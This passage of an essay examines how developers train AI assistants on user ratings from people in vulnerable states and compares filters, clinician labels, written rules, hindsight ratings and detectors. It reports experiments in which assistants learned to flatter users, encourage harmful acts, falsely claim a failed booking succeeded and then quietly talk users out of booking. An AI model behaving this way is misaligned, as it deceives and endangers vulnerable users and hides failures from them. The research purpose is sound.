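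Regardless of the user's mental state, the developer also has reason to train the assistant not to confirm the plot, because the assistant can't see his street and would be wrong to tell anyone that such a plot was real. Confirmation could also lead to serious harm if he confronts or attacks a neighbour. A reply that acknowledges his fear and suggests that someone he trusts look at the evidence with him might give him much of what he wants now. If he gives that reply a thumbs-down because it sounds like a form letter, the complaint should count in full.

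The woman's thumbs-up for an accurate answer about cancer is a sound rating on the first night. By the fortieth, the repetition is evidence that compulsive anxiety drives both her question and her approval, and she may well say the next day that the answers aren't helping. That is enough reason to discount the rating but not to overrule it, because the harm builds slowly, she can still recover from it, and she understands the facts. The assistant could give one short, accurate answer and then turn to her worry, which may satisfy her both now and later. If she has made a plan like the one above, the developer has a much better case for training toward replies that follow it.

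*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) would go further in her case. It argues that professional codes already put long-term wellbeing above immediate reassurance, and that developers should include such commitments in the values they train on. But therapists apply those codes to patients who have agreed to therapy, and the woman has only asked a question.

A thumbs-up for help with a suicide plan meets the conditions for overruling a rating in an acute crisis, because death is irreversible and suicidal intent often fades within hours. The user may still value being kept company and asked about their pain, but no reply can both help with the plan and protect a user who may want to live tomorrow.

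If someone has wanted to die for years, the developer can't expect them to change their mind, so the reason for overruling their rating has to be the danger to people in a brief crisis. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* notes that every jurisdiction that permits assisted dying makes a finding of decision-making capacity a central precondition. A thumbs-up includes no such finding, so the developer doesn't know whether this user's wish is a considered decision or a symptom.

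### Four ratings that usually deserve protection

A woman believes that her dead grandmother's spirit guides her, and others in her religious community believe the same of their ancestors. She gives a thumbs-down to a reply that explains the experience as a symptom of grief. The assistant could have asked what the guidance means to her without claiming that the spirit is real or unreal. Her rating should count, because a developer who doubts that spirits exist has no reason to discount it except disagreement with her belief. That would change if she had stopped eating, or if a voice had begun ordering her to hurt someone, because those facts are evidence of danger whatever one thinks of her religion.

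People in crisis who get angry at a scripted hotline message are usually objecting to its tone or usefulness, and they can judge both. Kaveladze and colleagues want crisis support to be proportionate to the risk, and want people to be able to keep talking to an AI if they see it as their best available resource. A thumbs-down on a script that ends the conversation is good evidence for that approach. If the user is in immediate danger, the developer may still train the assistant to recommend emergency care and treat the complaint as criticism of the wording.

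Suppose a man with cancer understands his prognosis, discusses chemotherapy with his doctor and refuses it. He asks an assistant to help him write to his family, and gives it a thumbs-down when it urges him for the third time to reconsider. His choice may shorten his life, but that doesn't show that he made it because he was in a vulnerable state. His rating deserves full weight. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* reports broad agreement that graver and more lasting consequences call for stricter conditions before others accept a decision. That is a good reason to check carefully that he understands what he is refusing, but not to keep raising the standard until only people who accept treatment can meet it.

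The last case is a woman who has decided to take an illegal drug and asks how to reduce the danger. She gives a thumbs-up to practical safety advice and a thumbs-down to a lecture. Addiction may drive her drug use without driving her approval of the advice, which she is likely to endorse later if it keeps her alive. The advice is also a form of harm reduction, which aims to make risky behaviour less dangerous without requiring people to stop and is one of the principles Kaveladze and colleagues adopt from public health. These reasons for trusting her rating would not apply if she approved of a reply urging her to take the drug, like those the trained assistant gave in the simulated therapy conversations, or if she had said that she wanted to harm herself with the drug.

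### People who never come to share the clinicians' view

Some people never accept that they were ill. In the European study, more than a third of those who answered still did not approve of their admission after three months. A clinician may think such a patient hasn't recovered, while the patient may think the clinician was wrong from the start. If developers treated continued disagreement as proof of continued illness, no later opinion could count against them, and asking people to rate replies again would be pointless.

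Suppose the man sleeps well, returns to work and a year later still believes that his neighbours spied on him and that the assistant should have said so. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an assessor would ask whether he can use and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision. The UN committee would object to using the result to take that decision away from him. A developer can keep the assistant from claiming knowledge it doesn't have without settling this dispute. But the developer no longer has good grounds for saying that he would agree if he were well, and should give full weight to what he says about how the assistant treated him.

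People also disagree about which of a person's conflicting judgements should count more. Most would trust someone's view the morning after a suicidal crisis over their view during it. The choice is less clear when someone valued an intense religious experience at the time and, after treatment, dismisses it as illness. The later judgement might reflect better understanding or pressure from relatives and doctors, so coming later is not enough reason to favour it.

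Williams, Zannone and Mateen recognise that clinicians also differ. They propose that clinical professions work with people who have experienced mental illness to develop a set of values for AI that allows a range of therapeutic approaches. A user who distrusts psychiatry might still object that the professions would decide how wide that range is, but written values would at least give that user something specific to contest.

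The Mental Capacity Act's powers to act for people who lack capacity generally don't extend to those under 16, and Kaveladze and colleagues accept stricter safeguards and reasonable limits on agency for younger children. A developer could therefore justify overruling a child's rating more readily than an adult's. People who agree on that may still disagree about whether to overrule a 15-year-old's thumbs-down on a reply that suggests telling their parents.

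## Ways to train without following harmful ratings, and their limits

A developer that stops following some user ratings has several other ways to train the assistant. It could filter harmful replies out of the training data, even if users rated them highly. It could get labels from clinicians, written rules, or the same users at a later date. It could also let users rate a reply's warmth and have someone else rate its content. Researchers and companies have tried several of these methods, but rarely with people known to be in a vulnerable state.

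### Filters that veto well-rated replies

A filter reads the rated conversations before training and removes those with a harmful reply. Like the penalty for agreement described earlier, it needs a program that can recognise what it is meant to stop. That can look easy. Anyone reading the simulated pharmacist's conversation could see that the assistant should not have praised her plan to sell medication from work, even though she rated the reply highly. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini veto such conversations, and tried four versions of the filter:

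- a general instruction to decide whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful
- a longer set of principles, similar to a constitution
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with every conversation above 2 removed
- the general instruction again, but with the vetoed replies added to the thumbs-down examples instead of thrown away

The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the harm score and the extra thumbs-down examples did not add up when the two were used together. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful behaviour. The assistant then trained only on borderline cases that the filter had judged harmless, but it still learned to consistently encourage harmful behaviour.

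User ratings of the replies that pass the filter probably explain this. Suppose the filter passes any reply with a harm score of 2 or less, and gameable users prefer a reply that scores 1.9 to one that scores 1.2. Training on the replies that pass still moves the assistant towards 1.9, so more of its next replies score above 2. Discarding those replies stops them from reinforcing the behaviour but doesn't teach the assistant to avoid it. Adding them to the thumbs-down examples should teach the assistant to avoid it, but this version did not clearly beat the others.

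In another experiment, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool always failed with an error that they couldn't see. Without a filter, the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Adding a filter stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. The filter had access to the error, and the researchers had told it that hiding errors from the user was deception. It still struggled to recognise gentle discouragement as harmful, and a real developer would probably find such discouragement harder to notice than a false claim about a ticket.

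A filter could easily catch a reply telling the man that his neighbours are spying on him. The assistant might then learn to ask leading questions, such as who else had been near his router, though nobody has tested this. A filter would not protect the woman who fears cancer, because each reassuring reply is harmless when read alone. Filters work best on replies that help with suicide plans, since a reader can usually recognise such help from the reply itself.

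Williams and colleagues also mixed published safety data into every round of training. The data came from two collections in which people had compared safer and less safe replies. They used the preferred replies as thumbs-up examples and the rejected ones as thumbs-down examples. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training data, the assistant's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little. But its scores on the standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language improved, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

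A likely reason is that safety data mostly come from other kinds of conversation. The assistant learns from them how to answer an openly dangerous request, but the only examples with a gullible patient who wants encouragement are still rated by that patient. Safety data from the same kind of conversation might work better, but someone would have to label them.

### Labels from clinicians

If clinicians choose between the replies, the user's state no longer affects the label. In the worked example, the assistant confirmed the plot half the time because 75% of raters chose that reply. If only 5% of clinicians chose it, the trained assistant would confirm the plot in about one reply in 3,250.

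Clinicians disagree about much of how an assistant should reply, though they may well agree that it shouldn't confirm a user's belief in a plot. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to 90 invented messages about problems such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts and compulsions. After 90 minutes of joint training, each psychiatrist independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness, possible harm and how clearly the reply explained the limits of an AI.

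The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between the raters or from chance. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The figure ranged from 0.087 for setting out the limits of an AI to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.269 for all qualities together. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall figure to 0.525, but no quality reached 0.60, the usual threshold for good agreement.

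According to the paper's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, but the detailed results show slightly more disagreement about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. For both hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, a psychiatrist's score was about 0.6 points from the three-person average, compared with 0.46 points for attention-deficit disorder.

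Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different standards and applied them consistently. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and objected to safe replies so cold that the person might close the chat. A third wanted replies to allow for the user's culture, and gave high marks for setting limits only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. This third psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for setting limits, including 163 of the 170 that the first psychiatrist gave a 4.

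Averaging works well when people apply the same standard and make random mistakes, but it hides disagreement when they apply different standards. A reply that one clinician scores 5 and another scores 1 averages 3, the same as a reply that both consider mediocre, so a reward model trained on averages learns the same score for both replies. If clinicians instead compare two replies and split evenly, the reward gap is zero. If the developer then hires more clinicians from one school of thought, until two-thirds favour one reply, the gap becomes ln 2. With λ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of that reply by four. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe averaging as a policy choice that people mistake for a neutral calculation.

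One recommendation is that developers ask clinicians to state their approach before they start rating, and keep the ratings from each approach separate. Developers could also send the replies that divide clinicians most to human reviewers. A crisis line could use the separate ratings to favour the approach that fits its callers. Developers of a general assistant can't do this so easily, because they don't know whether the next user will be in danger or only curious, and the assistant must still give one reply.

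The study has clear limits. It used three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and each scored a reply only once, so nobody knows how consistent each psychiatrist's scores would have been. The paper also describes 5 as the best harm score in one place and the most harmful in another. The intraclass correlation falls when replies are very similar, even if raters nearly agree. The study also didn't ask the psychiatrists to choose between a reply that confirmed a delusion and one that didn't, a choice on which they might have been unanimous.

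Raters agree more when the questions are simpler. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six mental health professionals judged replies to messages about suicide, self-harm and despair against five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply checked for risk and whether it referred the person to outside help. Their agreement was 0.697 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But answering a yes-or-no question about whether a reply has a feature doesn't settle whether it should have it. The psychiatrists in the other study would probably have agreed about which replies said "I'm an AI" while still disagreeing about whether it mattered. With yes-or-no criteria, the labels are consistent because whoever chose the criteria has already settled that dispute.

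OpenAI's clinicians, who agreed 71–77% of the time, also judged replies simply as desirable or undesirable, so chance inflates their agreement. If each clinician called half the replies desirable at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time. If each called 80% desirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% agreement would be only slightly better than chance.

OpenAI has nonetheless relied on clinicians both to improve and to check its models. It draws on a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. For the October 2025 update to GPT-5, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations and found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Because the same reviewers assessed both models, disagreement over standards affects this comparison less than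 it would affect a standalone score out of five.

### Written rules and AI graders

A developer can also write rules for how the assistant should reply. An AI grader then judges replies against those rules, and training rewards the replies it rates higher, whatever users thought of them.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives self-harm instructions as an example of "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm". The model should normally do what users ask, but for certain categories of request it must refuse or give only the safe part of an answer. That version also added guidance on delusions and mania. In a summary reproduced in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, OpenAI's Jason Wolfe writes that the model should respond by "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs", and should avoid encouraging isolation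 or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that, for teenagers, the model should put safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". A rule like this would often settle whether to follow a teenager's thumbs-down in training, without anyone having to examine the rating.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Claude may support someone who depends on it emotionally, while showing that it cares whether they have other support. Claude must also refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk. The instructions Anthropic published in 2025 for its Claude app told the model not to reinforce a user's beliefs if it noticed signs of mania or psychosis that the user seemed unaware of.

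Williams, Zannone and Mateen think developers' constitutions are too general to produce good clinical behaviour. They say constitutions lack, for example, rules to withhold reassurance that would reinforce avoidance and to challenge distorted beliefs gently instead of repeating them back. OpenAI's wording on ungrounded beliefs partly answers the complaint about distorted beliefs. The one about reassurance is harder to answer, because a grader told to value honesty, kindness and the user's considered wishes would have no rule for when to stop answering. It could approve a fortieth accurate answer to someone seeking reassurance about cancer.

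The grader can also make mistakes. It may have learned from the same user-pleasing data as the assistant, and a reward model trained to imitate its judgements would learn its mistakes too. Williams, Zannone and Mateen warn that models could end up supervising themselves. In the booking experiment, a grader with explicit instructions still failed to notice that the assistant was discouraging users. Cai and colleagues improved a GPT-4o grader by giving it examples of experts' step-by-step reasoning. Its scores then correlated with the experts' scores at just over 0.45, compared with 0.1–0.2 for an earlier method, but that still leaves most of the variation in the experts' scores unexplained.

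A model that recognises a crisis doesn't necessarily respond well to one. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) had three models sort messages into six kinds of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts and panic, or none. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of human experts most closely. But when the researchers tested five models as assistants, GPT-4o-mini gave markedly more unsafe replies than GPT-5-nano or DeepSeek-V3.2. Developers therefore need to test a grader on the specific judgement it will make.

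OpenAI's October 2025 results are the most detailed any company has published on these three problems. The automated scores show how many replies to difficult test conversations complied with OpenAI's rules before and after the update to GPT-5. The last two columns show how much undesirable replies decreased, first as judged by clinicians and then as estimated by OpenAI for real use.

| Problem | Automated score before | Automated score after | Fall since GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Estimated fall in real use |
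|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | 80% |

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a supplement to its safety report on the model, the company built the mental health and reliance tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally, so the older model was bound to do badly on them. The clinicians' figures are less dramatic, but they use GPT-4o as the starting point, so they can't be compared directly with the automated scores. OpenAI also changed the product, for instance by sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and its estimate for real use can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of training. None of the results shows whether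 users preferred the new replies.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Clinicians advised on when to create these notes and how long to use them. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests spanning several conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so this could be a rise from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

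These notes address a weakness of rating one conversation at a time, because a request that looks harmless by itself can mean something different after what the user asked the night before. But the notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the woman's fortieth question about cancer would still look like her first to a grader.

### Asking the same person later

Users can still rate an assistant's advice, but later, when the consequences are clearer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is an AI shop assistant. A customer who wants a television with a certain feature rates the advice before buying one. Because the rating depends on what the customer expects, the assistant can raise it by hiding that a television lacks the feature. In their experiments, training on such ratings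 taught assistants to mislead people.

Liang and colleagues instead showed the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The customer buys the television, finds the feature missing, and only then rates the advice. Assistants trained on these ratings were more truthful and more useful to people. The method also worked for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The researchers argue that simulated outcomes can help even if the assistant's own model generates them, because the rating no longer depends on beliefs the reply has shaped.

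Whether the television has the feature is easy to check, but nobody can simulate as confidently what happens to the man after a reply confirms the plot. In one simulation he confronts a neighbour and regrets it, while in another he becomes more certain and is grateful for the support. Someone has to decide which outcome is more likely, and whether the simulated man recovers. The resulting rating would reflect that person's opinion of the reply at least as much as the man's.

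Asking real people avoids this problem. A developer could ask the woman a week later whether the conversations had left her less worried, and could show a person who had survived a suicidal crisis the reply they once approved. Answering would have to be optional, since rereading such a conversation could be distressing. The developer would also need a way to reach the person again, which is difficult if, like Anthropic, it separates feedback from the user's identity to protect privacy.

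The people who answer a second time will differ from those who don't. Some of those who don't may have died, be in hospital, or have stopped using the assistant because of what it did to them. Suppose 100 people gave a thumbs-up to replies that confirmed a delusion, and 60 of them would now reverse it. If only 20% of those 60 respond, because most have left, while 60% of the other 40 do, the developer receives 12 reversals and 24 repeated thumbs-ups. It would conclude that a third of people had changed their minds, when 60% had.

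The error could also go the other way. People who still believe in a plot may distrust a company that writes to ask about it, so those who recovered would be overrepresented among the replies. Because 64 of the 100 people didn't reply, the 12 reversals show only that the true figure is between 12% and 76%. A developer could narrow this range by making a serious effort to reach a small random sample of those 64.

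Even with complete answers, a delay helps only if the state passes, and the man's delusion may last for months.

### Separate verdicts on warmth and substance

Coyne's advice to collect separate judgements about different qualities suggests another method. The developer relies on users only for how a reply felt, and uses clinicians, written rules or other raters to judge whether its content was good.

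In a simple version, one reward model predicts users' scores for warmth, another predicts other raters' scores for substance, and the developer adds the two predictions. The scores in this example are invented.

| Reply to the man | Warmth, from users | Substance, from other raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the plot | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Acknowledges his fear without agreeing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
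| Only refers him to a doctor | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Users rate the confirming reply highest, but the reply that acknowledges the user's fear gets the highest total score. Users' ratings still matter because the other raters see no difference in substance between that reply and the bare referral, so users' preference for the warmer one decides between them. Using their ratings this way would address the complaint that developers ignore what people in crisis think of scripted messages.

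The method fails if people can't answer the two questions separately. Someone who feels betrayed by a reply may call it cold however kindly it was worded. If the man's anger lowered the acknowledging reply's warmth score from 1 to −2, its total would fall to −1 and the confirming reply would score higher. Even experts can find such qualities hard to separate. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, ratings of the severity and likelihood of possible harm correlated at 0.91, as though they were one question. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for setting out an AI's limits correlated at 0.90, while another's showed almost no correlation.

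A developer could give substance more weight, or let warmth decide only between replies that meet a minimum standard of substance. The second option has the same weakness as a filter, because users' preferences would push the assistant towards the warmest reply that only just meets the standard. It would be safer to keep rewarding better substance above that minimum.

People who have recovered from a vulnerable state could supply some of the ratings of a reply's substance. They may know why a reply that looks reasonable to a clinician feels like an accusation, and how a comforting one worked out a month later. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had mental health experts and people with lived experience label messages, and included both in the team that designed their test of replies. This is a precedent for involving people with lived experience, though the published comparison doesn't show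 how their judgements differed from clinicians'.

Recovered raters can't represent every user in crisis or with delusions. One person's delusion about neighbours may have little in common with another's about God, and memories of a crisis fade. Jafari and colleagues expect that including patients, carers and peer supporters would increase disagreement, since each group experiences care differently. The developer must also decide who counts as recovered. If it accepts only people who now agree with their diagnosis, it will select those most likely to share the clinicians' view. Raters would need support and the freedom to stop, because they would be reading about experiences like their own.

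### Finding the ratings to treat differently

A developer who wants to discount some ratings, ask certain users again or send their conversations to other raters must first identify the conversations that come from people in a vulnerable state. Suppose these make up one in 1,000 rated conversations, and a detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of the rest (its specificity).

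Among 100,000 conversations, 100 come from people in such a state, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct, which is similar to the earlier example of psychosis and mania.

Discarding every flagged rating would remove only 1.1% of the developer's data and would hardly change the assistant's average behavior across all subjects. But a flag alone is a poor reason to discard a rating, because a flagged user has only an 8% chance of being in a vulnerable state, far below the "more likely than not" standard proposed earlier. If the developer instead reduced each rating's weight by the chance that the user's state drove it, a flagged rating would lose at most 8% of its weight.

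A second detector could help. If it were as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, running it on the flagged conversations would leave 81 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones, so 89% would be right. But the two together would miss 19 of the 100 cases instead of 10, and two programs that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. A person's sleep, or an abrupt change from how they usually write, would be more independent evidence, but using it means collecting more private information about people who may be well.

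Looking only at conversations about plots also changes how often the detector's flags are right. If half of the people in these conversations hold a delusion, about 99% of the original detector's flags would be right. But it probably wouldn't keep its 99% specificity, because someone whose neighbour really is harassing them may write much like someone with a delusion. If the detector wrongly flagged 40% of people whose fears were sound, only 69% of its flags would be right.

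False positives therefore fall more heavily on some people than on others. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations come from people who really are being stalked, and that the detector wrongly flags 20% of them, or 400 of its 999 false positives. The detector's overall specificity would still be 99%, but the people being stalked would lose 20% of their ratings, while everyone else outside a vulnerable state would lose about 0.6%.

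Those 400 ratings are a tiny part of the data, but they are a fifth of the direct evidence on how to answer someone who is being stalked. They also probably come from the most frightened people, whose messages most resemble a delusion. If the assistant began to treat such people as deluded, their complaints would be among the ratings most likely to be removed. The same could happen to people who describe religious experiences, who write in a second language or a dialect the detector handles badly, or who mention a diagnosis while asking about something else.

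A detector's misses are also unlikely to be random. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five assistants they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. If a detector shares this weakness, the state-driven ratings that remain in the data will come mostly from people who hint at their distress, and the assistant may go on learning to please them. Their six crisis categories also leave out delusions and compulsive reassurance-seeking, so even a perfect detector of those six could miss the man and the woman.

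Developers can reduce the damage from false positives by reviewing flagged ratings instead of deleting them. In this example, other raters would have to read 1,089 of 100,000 conversations, which is manageable but would expose people's most private messages to more readers. Developers could also compare flag rates across topics, languages and dialects, and have people check a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate what the detector misses. They could keep every complaint about tone or usefulness, flagged or not.
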